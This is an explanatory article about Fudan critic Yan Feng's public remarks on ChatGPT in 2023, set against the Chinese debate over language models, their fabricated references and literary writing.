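# Yan Feng's Weibo commentary on ChatGPT in early 2023

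## Who is Yan Feng, and what was ChatGPT to Chinese users in early 2023?

Yan Feng (严锋) is a professor of Chinese literature at Fudan University in Shanghai who comments on science fiction, video games and new technology. In 2023 he spoke publicly about ChatGPT, the chatbot that the American company OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that can write because it was trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Much of the discussion in China took place on Weibo, China's largest microblogging platform, where users post publicly and share one another's posts. The press reported remarks that Yan made in April and August 2023, but there is no known surviving copy of any Weibo posts he wrote about ChatGPT in the first months of that year.

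A chemist at Suzhou University and a physicist at Hong Kong Polytechnic University are also named 严锋, so the name alone does not identify the literary critic on a page about science or computing.

### A literary critic drawn to technology

Yan's field is modern Chinese and comparative literature. He was a visiting scholar at the Harvard-Yenching Institute from January to November 2004, and the institute's profile from that time, *YAN Feng*, also lists a special interest in how literature and other art forms interact in a society under reform.

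Science fiction was a marginal subject for a Chinese literature department at that time. Song 宋 (2016), in *再現「不可見」之物*, a study of the genre's "new wave", writes that critics began to take an interest only in 2010, when the young writer Fei Dao compared science fiction to a lonely army lying in ambush. By 2018 Yan was chairing discussions with some of its leading authors. Song 宋 (2022), in *在香港看見科幻*, recalls one in Hong Kong with Egoyan Zheng, Chen Qiufan and Han Song, who joined by video from Beijing.

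Yan pays close attention to prose in his criticism. At the Shanghai Book Fair in August 2023, he shared a stage with Jiang Xiaoyuan of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, who held that ideas are the soul of science fiction. Wei 卫 (2023) reported in *能否超越作家，成为“更高级说书人”* that Yan answered that language is still its most important part. He defended two authors whom readers often call poor stylists. He said Isaac Asimov's sentences look plain but are exact, forceful and alive. He admired the scenes with ancient Chinese kings and Pope Gregory in Liu Cixin's *The Three-Body Problem* for their cold, violent black humour. His remarks on ChatGPT that day showed the same concern with language.

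His fullest statement on fiction and technology from the spring of 2023 is a conversation with Ma Boyong, a popular historical novelist, which the Shanghai magazine *Xinmin Weekly* 新民周刊 printed on 10 April. They discuss the web novelist Tianrui Shuofu, whose *We Live in Nanjing* links a schoolboy in 2019 and a girl in the ruined city of 2040 by amateur radio. The conversation begins with the idea that readers want the truth of a realist classic such as *Dream of the Red Chamber*, although it weighs on them, and also want to fly to the moon. Literature used to serve these two wishes separately, but science and technology now join them, because the old dreams have come back in a practical, technical form.

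Yan's example is radio. He had loved it since childhood and read a magazine called *Radio*, and for him the device turned dreams into reality. He also used the idea to ask what a specifically Chinese science fiction might be. Western science fiction, in his account, has a religious root, a longing for a world beyond this one, which Chinese tradition lacks. He thought everyday life could take its place. The novel drew him in because he had lived in Nanjing and knew its lake and streets. He also counted time spent online as part of everyday life.

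Later in the same conversation, 新民周刊 reports, Yan described literature as the art of the "familiar stranger", in which the balance between the real and the strange shifts from one age to the next. Liu Cixin's aliens, who dry themselves out to survive, are still modeled on human life. Yan concluded that readers who were once content with *Dream of the Red Chamber* now need a science fiction version of it. This is a critic's argument about genre, and he offered no evidence that readers had changed. But it does show that he saw new machines as things that fiction had already imagined and that were now entering ordinary life.

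At a World Book Day event in April 2024, Yan admitted that new technologies and media attract him easily, and that in recent years he had perhaps followed virtual reality and games more closely than literature. Xuan 宣 (2024), who covered the event for the Shanghai daily *Wenhui Bao*, reports that he also complained about "social networks", where advanced technology had brought conflict instead of the dialogue people had imagined. He clearly used such networks, but Xuan does not name Weibo or indicate how many followers he had.

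### ChatGPT reaches mainland China

Chinese newspapers were covering ChatGPT within weeks of its release. On 20 December 2022, *Wenhui Bao* 文汇报 (2022) reported that the chatbot had passed a million users in five days and that OpenAI had temporarily closed registration because of demand. The article described it writing code, short detective stories and dialogue in the voices of characters from the sitcom *Friends*, and predicted that it would affect search engines more than chat applications.

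OpenAI did not accept registrations from mainland China or Hong Kong, although the Chinese authorities had not blocked ChatGPT, according to a Reuters report cited in *ChatGPT in China*, What's on Weibo's English-language survey of the online discussion in mid-February 2023. Many shops on the shopping site Taobao sold ready-made accounts to people who could not register, until about 9 February, when users noticed that Taobao had begun to censor such offers. Similar services also disappeared from the messaging app WeChat.

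Interest in ChatGPT surged after the Spring Festival, which fell on 22 January in 2023. People who had access posted what it wrote for them, from poems about Chinese cities to ideas for breakfast. Hu Xijin, the former editor of the *Global Times*, was pleased that it had praised him, and joked that Chinese companies should keep to the same standard. A Weibo hashtag about ten professions that ChatGPT might replace drew more than 120 million views, and another about Noam Chomsky's charge that the program was high-tech plagiarism drew 56 million. These figures measure exposure to the hashtags, not use of ChatGPT. Because registration was closed to mainland China, much of that audience probably knew ChatGPT only from answers others had chosen to post, and could not repeat a question to see whether the answer changed.

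Chinese companies had little to offer users yet. In late February, *Wenhui Bao* 文汇报 (2023) listed Baidu, Alibaba, JD.com, Huawei and NetEase among the firms building similar products. Baidu planned to open its chatbot to the public in March, and Alibaba was still testing its own on employees. Zhang Xiangyu, who led basic research at the Chinese AI company Megvii, had been trying out ChatGPT every day since its release. He cared more about its logic than its knowledge, and its grasp of long conversations had far exceeded his expectations.

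One of the first Chinese counterparts to ChatGPT came from Yan's university, Fudan. On 20 February 2023, a computer science team under Qiu Xipeng opened a chatbot called MOSS to public testing. SHINE's *Fudan's ChatGPT-like chatbot 'achieves fundamental functions'* (2023) records that it quickly reached Weibo's list of trending topics and that the rush of visitors crashed its server. The team named it after the quantum computer in *The Wandering Earth 2*, a science fiction film then in cinemas, a small example of the exchange between fiction and technology that interested Yan. The university newspaper's account of the project does not mention him.

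That account, Fudan University 复旦大学's *复旦团队发布MOSS模型，研究成果将开源* (2023), acknowledges the program's weaknesses. MOSS was about a tenth of ChatGPT's size, and testers found that it often produced nonsense in a serious tone, though it had "that ChatGPT flavour". Qiu explained that most facts are rare ones, which a small model with little user data tends to miss. He asked the public to judge its ability to understand and learn instead. His team had been excited just before the Spring Festival, when a doctoral student typed a question in Chinese and MOSS answered it correctly in English. Chinese made up less than 0.1 per cent of its training data at that point, and nobody had taught it to translate. Qiu also gave a reason for building a Chinese model, which was that ChatGPT was not open to mainland China.

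### How a language model writes, and why it makes things up

*Wenhui Bao* 文汇报 introduced the technology to its readers with a story by Liu Cixin. In "Cloud of Poems", aliens who cannot equal the Tang poet Li Bai use a quantum computer to write out and store every possible combination of Chinese characters, and so every poem anyone could write. The comparison conveys the technology's scale but does not explain how it works. The aliens cannot tell the good poems in their store from the rubbish. A language model stores no such list and instead calculates which continuations are likely at each point in a text.

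It does this one small piece at a time. A piece may be a character, a word or part of a word. The model takes all the text so far and gives a probability to every piece that could come next. The program then picks one, usually from among the likelier ones, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation with the longer text. The newspaper's example begins with 你好, which on its own means "hello". Add 吗 and it becomes "how are you?"; add 美 and it becomes "you are so beautiful"; add 高 and it becomes "you are so tall". Each is good Chinese, and the choice among them shapes everything that follows. Written as a formula, the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its pieces, each given the pieces before it:

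P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The probabilities come from training. The model predicts the next piece of an existing text, and a procedure compares the prediction with the actual next piece, then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make that piece a little more likely. GPT-3, a 2020 forerunner of ChatGPT, had 175 billion parameters. After enough rounds, the model has learned grammar, idiom, the format of a business letter and many facts, since all of these help with prediction. According to Fudan University 复旦大学, the philosopher Xu Yingjin gave an example in a lecture there in May 2023. If a model is given the first half of the proverb "a long road proves a horse's strength, and time reveals a person's heart", it will supply the second half.

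A model with this training alone writes fluently, but often doesn't write what the user wanted, so OpenAI added another stage. *ChatGPT 调研报告*, a survey from the Harbin Institute of Technology (Che 车, Yang 杨 and colleagues, 2023), describes it in detail. People rank several answers to the same request. OpenAI uses the rankings to train a second model that scores answers as those people would, and then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score higher. This made ChatGPT more helpful and polite, but also long-winded, because the rankers tended to prefer longer answers, which looked more complete.

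The program does not have to check a sentence against the world at any point in this process. True statements are often likely because people have written them down many times, so the model is mostly right on common subjects. Where the training text is thin, the model still produces a likely next piece, with the same smooth grammar and confident tone. The result can be a fabrication, a false fact or non-existent source presented as real, which people often call a hallucination. Che 车 and colleagues note that a language model accepts ordinary questions, while a database requires a special query language, but that the model holds facts less precisely. The later training did not eliminate fabrication. According to OpenAI, as cited by the Harbin researchers, the ranking stage had no fixed source of correct answers, and the example answers reflected what the human trainers knew, which did not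 always match what the model had learned.

Xu went further and concluded from the proverb that the model completes the line without understanding it, but this is open to dispute. Qiu and the Harbin researchers credited these models with some capacity for reasoning, and a program that answers a Chinese question in English is doing more than finishing a familiar phrase. Even a model that reasons well, though, could fabricate an answer when it lacks the fact it needs.

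Some of the clearest Chinese examples come from literature. On 24 February 2023 the Harbin team asked ChatGPT how Lin Daiyu uprooted a willow tree. Lin is the frail heroine of *Dream of the Red Chamber*, and the character who uproots a willow is a brawny monk in another novel, *Water Margin*. ChatGPT called the scene a famous passage and narrated it at length, including the helpers she called in and the symbolism of her struggle. The team also asked whether Lu Xun and Zhou Shuren were the same person. Lu Xun was the pen name of Zhou Shuren, the founder of modern Chinese fiction. ChatGPT gave Zhou Shuren as Lu Xun's real name but insisted in the same answer that they were two different writers. When the tester objected, it gave a separate birth year for each.

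Any Chinese reader with a secondary education would catch those mistakes, but other fabrications take work to expose. Chen 陈 (2023) reports that a journalist at *Xinmin Weekly* asked ChatGPT for experts in a certain field and received eight names, each with a speciality and a different university. The journalist contacted the universities and found that none of the eight people existed.

A made-up example shows why such answers are so convincing. Suppose a model has to produce a reference with four parts, the author, title, journal and year, and gets each part right with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The whole reference will be right with probability 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent, and exactly one part will be wrong with the same probability, 4 × 0.2 × 0.8³. A reader who checks only the author's name will accept 80 per cent of the references, and nearly half of those will be wrong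 somewhere else. In a real model the parts are not independent, since it predicts the title based partly on the author's name. If the parts were always either all right or all wrong, the whole reference would be right 80 per cent of the time. But this dependence can also make a mistake harder to notice, because a wrong author may lead to a title which that author could well have written.

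## What did Yan Feng say about ChatGPT, and what survives of his posts?

No Weibo post by Yan Feng about ChatGPT from December 2022 to April 2023 has turned up, whether as an original, a repost or a press quotation. He may still have posted about it, since Weibo users can delete or hide their posts. Nobody can now say what he asked the chatbot, what it answered, or whether he caught it making something up. His documented views come from two public events in Shanghai, a forum at his own university in April 2023 and a discussion at the Shanghai Book Fair that August, and only the report on the August event quotes him by name.

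### The Fudan forum of 1 April 2023

Yan was one of four speakers invited to "Beyond ChatGPT", a forum held by Fudan's School of Management. The others were Qiu Xipeng, whose team had opened MOSS to the public six weeks earlier, Zhang Cheng, a professor at the school, and Shen Libin, who founded and runs the Shanghai technology company Leyan. The report in the university newspaper, 复旦大学 (2023), opens with the question of whether language models will rewrite human civilisation once they match human values and ways of thinking and are put to work in the real world. It includes the panel's answers but doesn't attribute them to individual speakers.

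The speakers expected language models to disrupt every industry. They also thought that AI could not replace people at work, because people are adaptable and would use it to do their jobs better. Yet according to one of the unattributed quotations, machines can fully take over a large part of repetitive labour. These two claims are compatible if every job includes some work that is not repetitive and employers keep paying people for that work alone, as the panel seems to have assumed.

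The panel was sure that ChatGPT would make a good writing assistant. It expected the program to affect creative writing, as well as research and teaching in Chinese literature, but held that literature needs imagination and that people in the humanities and social sciences could not yet rely on the program entirely. These views may be Yan's, since he was the only literary scholar present, but Qiu, who had been explaining to the public why MOSS got rare facts wrong, had as good a reason to warn against relying on such a program.

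The panel also said that ChatGPT can re-summarise what people have already written, while people gain knowledge by observing reality and reasoning about it. In August, Yan made a related point under his own name.

### "ChatGPT's world is language"

The Book Fair discussion, titled "Will ChatGPT affect science fiction writing?", took place on 19 August 2023 at the award ceremony for a science fiction prize run by the publisher Dook 读客. Yan defended the prose of Isaac Asimov and Liu Cixin, then turned to ChatGPT. According to Wei 卫's report, he said that ChatGPT's world is language, but that it also pushes language to an extreme, even to a point of crisis, and is driving a new linguistic turn in the twenty-first century. Wei records no further explanation, so any fuller account of what Yan meant is an interpretation.

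The original ChatGPT took in text and produced text. It could describe rain because it had learned from many sentences about rain, but it had no sensory experience of rain. Structuralist literary critics, following the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure, had long before held that a word gets its meaning from its differences from other words, and a language model at first seems to be built on that principle.

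The literary theorist Nan Fan (2025), in *语言与经验*, makes the same comparison but sees an important difference. Structuralism tended to exclude historical change, whereas a model's statistics capture some of it because people's use of words changes with their society. Nan Fan still thinks that a model works only by the internal rules of language, cannot report on events as they happen, and has no lived experience behind its texts. Searching the web answers part of this objection, though a chatbot that does so still relies on other people's reports. Yan's phrase is therefore accurate about what the early program received, but it understates what the program could learn, since people's sentences about the world contain a good deal of information about it.

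Some engineers share the underlying worry. In a July 2026 speech, Su Hao (2026), who heads a Fudan institute for robotics and other "physical intelligence", called language only a projection of the world. He said a model can write that a dropped cup will break but has never felt the weight of one, and he blamed much of models' fabrication on this lack of a body. Yan's description was soon out of date, because in September 2023, a month after the Book Fair, OpenAI began letting paying users show ChatGPT pictures and talk to it aloud.

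It is less clear what the "crisis" of language might be. One possibility is that a well-made paragraph is no longer fair evidence that somebody took trouble over it and probably knew something about the subject, because a chatbot can produce one in seconds about experts who do not exist. Style also becomes a poor guide to authorship. Chen 陈 reports that Shi Yong, a data scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, gave ChatGPT verse he had written himself, and that it variously named Lu Xun and the Tang poet Wang Zhihuan as the author.

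On this reading, the crisis extends to Yan's own criticism. A chatbot can write plainly and concisely, so a critic who admires Asimov's language has to explain what Asimov's sentences have that the chatbot's lack. Yan would probably answer that Asimov's sentences are alive, but that is hard to demonstrate.

"Linguistic turn" is a loose translation of Yan's phrase in Wei's report, 语言学转型, which literally means "transformation of linguistics". Chinese philosophers usually write 转向 for "turn", but the word "new" suggests that Yan had an earlier turn in mind. In the twentieth century, many philosophers came to treat their problems as problems of language. For example, they asked how sentences about minds get their meaning instead of asking what a mind is. Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote that the limits of his language meant the limits of his world, and Yan's remark makes ChatGPT sound like a literal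 case of this.

A new turn would require scholars to change their questions, so a skilful machine is not enough by itself. There are signs of this change in linguistics, where programs that learned grammar from text alone have revived the argument over Noam Chomsky's view that people are born with much of it. This is the best evidence for Yan's phrase if he meant it literally. If he meant philosophy, he was making a forecast, and Wei's report gives no example to judge it by.

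### Jiang Xiaoyuan puts ideas first

Jiang Xiaoyuan judged science fiction by whether it expressed its author's understanding of the world and whether it offered a "spectacle", something readers have rarely seen anyone imagine. His example was *Yulong yin* 玉龙吟, the bronze prize winner, which combines ancient Chinese culture with modern technology and an imagined future. Plot mattered less to him. He pointed out that Olaf Stapledon's *Star Maker* is a classic even though its main character does nothing but think in many scenes.

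Jiang also cared about style, and said he could tolerate a weak plot but not bad prose. So he thought bad writing could ruin a book, but that a great one also needed ideas. Yan gave more weight to language, but allowed that critics could judge literary quality in more than one way. Yao Haijun, deputy editor of the magazine *Science Fiction World*, instead wanted empathy and insight into present-day society.

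Yan's view gives writers more to fear from ChatGPT than Jiang's does. If Yan is right, a program that writes competent prose can do some of what matters most in literature, whereas for Jiang it meets only a minimum requirement, without touching the soul of the work. Yan was cheerful about ChatGPT even so, because he thought that much of the work of writing is mechanical.

### Does the machine force writers to be more creative?

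Yan called ChatGPT's effect 创造力的倒逼, a pressure that forces people to be creative. The verb 倒逼 is common in Chinese policy writing, where it describes outside pressure that forces an institution to reform. In Wei's summary, Yan argues that language models are good at the mechanical labour in literary work, so human authors should focus on brainstorming and other more creative tasks. Yan added that the same pressure extends far beyond literature, into scholarship and education, and that many people had not yet adapted to it. Xu Yingjin 徐英瑾, the Fudan philosopher, used the same verb that year for what ChatGPT might do to academic training in China.

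Scholars whom Wei does not name gave an example of the mechanical part. They said a human author may describe a room rather drily, while a model will add a table and its material, a vase and its shape, and a watch and its colour. The prize organisers had not screened out or refused entries written with a model's help.

This argument depends on whether such details can be separated from invention. In a weak story the vase is only decoration and it hardly matters who put it there, but a better author shows who a character is by choosing what that character notices. Yan's favourite passages are of this second kind. The cold humour he admired in Liu Cixin's scenes with ancient kings lies in the details and the tone, and another writer could not easily have added it afterwards.

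Ma Boyong, the historical novelist who had talked with Yan about science fiction, described his method at Fudan three days after the April forum. 复旦大学 reports that he wrote his novel about the transport of lychees to the Tang court in eleven days, after more than ten years of gathering material. He had visited historical sites and museums, talked to fruit growers and studied maps of the route. He thinks wild ideas are not rare, and he values the knowledge to support one and the ability to turn it into a story. Ma was not talking about ChatGPT, but if he is right, brainstorming is the easy part of the work, and its value comes from the slow labour.

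It is also doubtful that AI will be limited to the mechanical part. In the conversation with Ma that 新民周刊 printed in April, Yan said that readers now needed a "Cyber Romance of the Three Kingdoms". That idea pairs a classic novel with a modern genre, and a chatbot can list a hundred such pairs in a minute. Liu Yang's *人工智能赋能的科幻创作路径革新* (2025) describes a science fiction writing course at Chongqing University that used AI to help students build imagined worlds, outline plots, describe scenes, revise drafts and adapt stories into short dramas. The course was partly meant to help students who were short of inspiration, which Yan expected people to supply. Liu made it a principle that the tools should not replace the student, and took measures against the loss of creativity that can come from depending on them.

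A month after the Book Fair, Shen Bin (2023) argued against Yan's kind of optimism in his *Xinmin Weekly* column, though without mentioning him. Shen had heard a Fudan professor of computer science tell a technology conference that ChatGPT and similar programs were depriving people of their ability to write. He described the fear that children would acquire a ghostwriter before they could compose a clear story or argument, and that schools would then stop insisting on writing. He then turned to Hegel's account of the master and the slave, in which the master leaves all the work to the slave and so never shapes anything himself, while the slave develops as a person through his labour. Someone who hands all his writing to a machine may end up like the master, formally in charge but no longer able to do the work.

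Shen relies on an analogy and one professor's opinion, but makes a point that Yan leaves out, which is that writers learn partly by doing the routine work. A student who struggles to describe a room learns what the description can omit, and later uses that judgment on harder things. Yan had decades of reading and writing behind him when ChatGPT appeared, so he could have it write a dull paragraph and still see what was wrong with the result. A beginner who does the same may never learn to see those faults. Yan's claim about the pressure to invent is plausible for experienced writers, but he explicitly extended it to education, and the effect on students could easily be the opposite.

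The pressure could also drive people out of writing. A writer whose routine work no longer pays may respond with something more original, but he may equally find another job. Screenwriters in the United States were on strike that summer, partly to stop studios from using language models to write scripts, while the scholars at the Book Fair saw no need for excessive worry. In a book launched at the same fair three years later, the physicist Zhang Yicheng argues that AI makes people more efficient but may weaken their will to produce new knowledge, according to 复旦大学's *AI时代，如何赋能个人* (2026).

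Settling the question for students would require comparing what they can write unaided after a year with a chatbot and after a year without one. Yan cited no such comparison, and there had hardly been time to make one by August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT's release.

### The "cyborg", and the years since

Yan joked at the same event that he had already been "cyborgised", or made part human and part machine, meaning that he often looked at problems from the combined standpoint of people and machines. The remark shows his attitude but gives little evidence of how he used ChatGPT, since Wei does not report Yan describing anything he wrote with it or any test he made of it.

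The idea also came up elsewhere at the fair. 文汇报 reported two days later that the technology writer Tu Zipei wanted people to become "intelligence-enhanced" and believed that good ideas come from a brain and a machine working together. Tu also warned that the programs still lacked originality and that it was unclear who owned what they wrote. Neither his view nor Yan's joke fits well with a division of labour in which the machine does the routine work and the human has the ideas. A cyborg combines human and machine, so it would be hard to say which of them had been creative.

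No statement by Yan about ChatGPT or later models has turned up from 2024 to 2026, so we can't tell whether he changed his mind. He remained active in science fiction. *科幻创作如何讲好中国故事* (2026), a newspaper digest of a panel at the 2025 Taishan Fantasy Conference, names him as the moderator. The panelists, Liu Cixin, Wang Jinkang, Han Song and Hai Ya, discussed how science fiction could tell China's stories well.

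## What did posts about testing ChatGPT add to the Chinese debate?

Weibo users wrote a great deal about ChatGPT in the months for which Yan's posts are missing. Tian, Tong and colleagues (2023) collected 145,219 posts by 49,358 users for *A Perspective Study on Chinese Social Media regarding LLM for Education*, covering 30 November 2022 to 4 May 2023. They searched for the hashtag #ChatGPT together with keywords such as "paper", "homework", "cheating" and "artificial intelligence". They divided the posts into those before and after the release of GPT-4, OpenAI's stronger model, in mid-March, and used a language model to label each post positive, negative or neutral.

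Before GPT-4, 82.7 per cent of posts about ChatGPT and education were neutral, 15 per cent were negative and 2.3 per cent were positive. Afterwards the positive share rose to 4.4 per cent and the negative share fell to 12.2 per cent. The changes were larger on narrower subjects. The negative share of posts about exams and cheating fell from 41.9 to 23.7 per cent, and the positive share of posts about homework rose from 4.7 to 17.9 per cent. Users worried about privacy, biased or inaccurate content, unfairness in education and dependence on the program.

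Most of these shifts are too large to be due to chance, but they don't show that GPT-4 changed anyone's mind. Only 5,780 users posted in both periods, less than a quarter of those who posted in the second, so much of the change may come from new people joining the discussion.

The labels also leave out what users learned from trying the program. Tian and colleagues list as positive a post by a user who found ChatGPT very useful for summaries and outlines but warned that many of its references were made up. The user had heard that GPT-4 had changed this. Ordinary users were thus already reporting fabricated references on Weibo, so a literary scholar who did the same would not have been the only one.

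The team later collected posts about Ernie Bot, Baidu's rival chatbot, and found 25,462 in its first fourteen months. That is about 1,800 a month, compared with 29,000 for ChatGPT, which is sixteen times as many. The ratio exaggerates the gap, because it compares ChatGPT's first five months, when it was a sensation, with a much longer period for Ernie Bot. The totals also equal the sum of the counts for each keyword, so a post that mentioned both "AI" and "homework" may count twice. Still, ChatGPT clearly attracted more discussion than Ernie Bot, even though only Ernie Bot was officially available in mainland China.

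### Tracing the influence of one account

Totals like these cannot show whether one account mattered, because the study counts every post equally, however many people read it, and doesn't break its results down by account. Fifty matching posts by Yan would make up about 0.03 per cent of the sample, and the search would have missed any he wrote without the hashtag.

Other evidence of a post's influence includes repost counts, which show how widely it was shared but not whether readers believed it. A citation in a newspaper shows that the post reached people outside Weibo. The best evidence would be a later writer who credits the post with an idea or repeats the test it describes.

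One experiment with ChatGPT in February 2023 had a documented public effect. On 16 February, residents of Hangzhou shared a screenshot of what looked like an official notice that the city would lift its number-plate restrictions on private cars from 1 March. ChatGPT had written the notice, and Zhang (2023) remarks in *China's ChatGPT Fever* on how well it imitated the language of local government. According to Sixth Tone's *A ChatGPT Gag Gone Wrong, a Police Probe, and a Sheepish Apology*, a local resident had produced it as a joke, and the rumours forced the police to respond and investigate.

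Nothing comparable has turned up for Yan, and no known later writer credits a post of his about ChatGPT. The nearest thing is his invitation to the Fudan forum of 1 April 2023, which 复旦大学 reported. It shows that the organisers thought a literary scholar with his interests worth hearing, but he taught at Fudan, and they could have invited him without having read his posts. The press report of his remarks in August is evidence of his standing as a speaker, not of anything he wrote on Weibo. His posts may still have had readers, because when a post is deleted, its repost count is lost too.

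Even if someone clearly repeated Yan's views, it would be hard to show that they came from him, because others had already published similar ones. In February 2023 the film and television producer Liu Zhenqi told the Global Times that chatbots might replace people who write "cheesy" commercial fiction, and would eventually push authors to work harder for better stories. Yan made much the same argument about pressure and creativity at the Book Fair six months later.

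### What journalists and novelists found

Liu's remarks come from Global Times' *Will AI chatbots like ChatGPT replace writers in near future?* (2023), which also describes a test by a novelist who writes under the pen name Chun Shanlei. She typed in a few keywords from a romance she was working on, and ChatGPT produced an 800-word story in a minute. Chun laughed out loud and gave it seven out of ten, but found the plot too simple, with no twists, and the style impersonal. Its Chinese also read a little strangely, as if translated from English.

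A Chinese reader was well placed to make her last observation. Tian and colleagues also mention unnatural Chinese and misunderstandings of Chinese culture among their explanations for why Weibo posts about ChatGPT in education were more negative than Twitter posts.

Some tests came out better. Yang Yang, a reporter for the Shanghai news site The Paper, tried the chatbot that Microsoft had added to its search engine Bing. Zhang reports that the chatbot wrote a suitably polite email from a sick student to a professor. It also correctly named Annie Ernaux as the winner of the 2022 Nobel Prize in Literature and listed its sources.

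In July, *Xinmin Weekly* opened an article with the question of whether Lu Xun and Zhou Shuren were the same man. The answer Chen 陈 quotes wrongly treats them as two people, calling Lu Xun a giant of modern literature and Zhou Shuren a noted contemporary writer with a sharp pen. The Harbin researchers had received a more muddled answer with the same error in February, so the error was not limited to one conversation.

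Such tests could not show how often ChatGPT went wrong, because people are more likely to share an absurd answer than a correct one. Chen does not quote the prompt for the magazine's other test, which produced the eight non-existent experts, so nobody else can repeat the test exactly.

### Brutus and the white truck

Two Chinese scholars published their questions and many of ChatGPT's answers, and came to very different conclusions. The Fudan philosopher Xu Yingjin set ChatGPT a literary task in *“常人”“自欺”与聊天软件* (2023). He started from Jean-Paul Sartre's account of self-deception, in which people hide their own freedom from themselves, like a waiter who believes he can only be a waiter. By Xu's standard, a program has the intelligence of a human writer if and only if its dialogue can reveal a character's inner struggle with self-deception.

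On 17 February 2023 he asked ChatGPT to write the last exchange between Brutus and Caesar, in Chinese with a Shakespearean flavour. Its Brutus said that irresistible forces were driving him and hoped that Caesar's soul would find peace in heaven, which seems out of place for a Roman in 44 BC. When Xu asked separately why the historical Brutus had killed Caesar, ChatGPT gave the textbook answer. He concluded that it had the knowledge but could not connect it to the scene.

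Xu then told ChatGPT to use the history, which improved the speech but filled it with stock phrases. He asked for an indecisive Brutus and got one who called Caesar a great leader and the country a mess. Finally he supplied the conflict himself, with Brutus acting half for political reasons and half because he and Caesar love the same woman. In the resulting dialogue, Caesar has to point out the contradiction, and Brutus replies that his love has gone beyond politics.

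Xu objected that a politician would disguise the private motive as a public one, and he wrote his own version to show how. His Brutus reveals the private motive by flying into a rage when he hears the woman's name. He shouts that the killing has nothing to do with her and changes the subject to Caesar's son by Cleopatra.

Xu's scene is better drama than ChatGPT's. But he set the task, judged the answers and wrote the competing text, and the prompts he describes never told the program that Brutus should conceal his motive. A fairer test would have shown both scenes to readers who did not know who wrote them. Many published novelists would also fail his standard. He predicted that future versions would fail too, partly because such systems learn from short passages and cannot relate distant parts of a long novel. Models can now process a whole novel at once, so that argument is outdated.

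Yuan Yulin, a linguist at the University of Macau and Peking University, tested understanding on a much smaller scale. In *如何测试ChatGPT的语义理解与常识推理水平？* (2024) he used Winograd schemas, which are pairs of sentences in which changing one word changes what a pronoun refers to. In an older example, a train travels at 120 kilometres an hour and a carriage at 18, and the program has to say which one "it" means in "it is faster". A program can answer that without comparing the numbers, because "train" and "fast" often occur together in text.

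Yuan removed this shortcut by using a white truck and a black car, neither of which is usually associated with speed. In one pair, the truck races past the car "because it is too fast" or "because it is too slow". In the other, the truck cannot catch the car for the same two reasons, which reverses the correct answers. ChatGPT got all four right. Someone guessing would do so one time in sixteen, so these four sentences alone are weak evidence, but ChatGPT also answered his other pairs correctly and gave sensible reasons.

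On 21 June 2023, Yuan asked ChatGPT three questions about family relationships, and it did less well on one of them. This question was how a man is related to his son's *shenshen*, the wife of the father's younger brother. ChatGPT suggested that she might be the man's brother's wife, which is right, or his sister, which is wrong. Yuan still judged its semantic understanding and common-sense reasoning close to human level. He accepted that it had no bodily experience of what words describe, but thought that demanding this was as unreasonable as demanding that aeroplanes flap their wings.

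The two results are compatible. Yuan used the paid service four months after Xu's test, when it already offered GPT-4, and a program may correctly identify the faster vehicle and still write a poor Brutus. Yuan's evidence is firmer, because anyone can check the answers he got, but it supports a narrower claim. In a lecture that May, reported by 复旦大学, Xu took the broader view that the model completes a proverb without understanding it, and Yuan's evidence counts against that view. Xu's test is closer to Yan's interests. In early 2023 ChatGPT could write serviceable lines, but a person had to supply the conflict and even then rewrite the scene. This roughly fits the division of labour Yan described in August.

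In *如何评估机器的语言能力？* (2023), Zhan Weidong of Peking University took a middle position. He had a model set questions and answer them, to see whether its understanding matched its writing. He thought scholars should keep looking for the limits of such programs, because the search also teaches people about themselves.

### Wang Anyi and Yu Hua on chance

According to a 新民周刊 article of 3 April 2023, Wang Anyi and Yu Hua, two of China's best-known novelists, defended human fiction by arguing that chance is at the core of literature. They said that life does not follow the usual rules, so it gives writers endless material that nothing else can replace.

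Wang had discussed a novel in which an old woman carries a bench to a bridge and prepares to jump into the river. She is neither destitute nor badly treated, and says only that life has no point. Wang thought the author had missed the chance this character offered, since such a moment could lift a story above daily life. Her example from Yu Hua's own work was *Chronicle of a Blood Merchant*, whose dutiful hero accepts another man's son and even goes with the boy to call back the sick father's soul.

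This criticism of language models has some merit, since they usually produce one of the likelier continuations. But a user can ask for an unlikely event, and the program can produce dozens. The old woman on the bridge is memorable because her act is surprising yet believable, and a writer has to recognise that quality to make use of it. Wang herself faulted a human author for missing it.

She also thought that ChatGPT needed tighter control because it searches and recombines existing work, which in literature raises the question of plagiarism. She compared it with AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. AlphaGo finds the best move at once, she said, but players have lost the pleasure of going back over a game together. This objection would apply even if a machine wrote well, because it concerns what people enjoy about the work.

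### How often did ChatGPT invent its references?

Unlike literary quality, the existence of a reference does not depend on who judges it, and researchers soon moved from anecdotes to counting fabrications. For *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (2023), Walters and Wilder asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for short papers on the same 42 subjects, from Stonehenge to Brexit. They made the requests in the first week of April 2023 and asked for at least five scholarly sources in each paper. They then searched library catalogues, databases and publishers' websites for all 636 works that the 84 papers cited.

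They found that 55 per cent of GPT-3.5's references were fabricated, against 18 per cent of GPT-4's, so the Weibo user who had heard that GPT-4 was better was right. Among the real references, 43 per cent of GPT-3.5's and 24 per cent of GPT-4's had a substantive error, such as a wrong date or page number. Overall, about a quarter of GPT-3.5's references and about five-eighths of GPT-4's were real and free of such errors.

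The invented references were hard to spot. Only 2 per cent of the invented articles were credited to an invented journal, so checking that the journal existed would rarely have exposed them. GPT-3.5 also gave web links for 18 per cent of invented works, compared with 5 per cent of real ones.

These figures are now out of date. For *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026) put 70 questions about orthopaedic treatment to ChatGPT-5 in February and March 2026, five times each. Of the 2,736 references it gave, 7.13 per cent were fabricated and just under half were correct in every detail. Only 28 of the 350 answers had a completely correct reference list. ChatGPT could search the web, but the researchers did not record when it did so. Their standard was stricter than that of Walters and Wilder, since they required a correct index number from the medical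 database PubMed and counted works missing from PubMed as fabricated. The fall from 55 to 7 per cent is therefore only a rough guide to progress.

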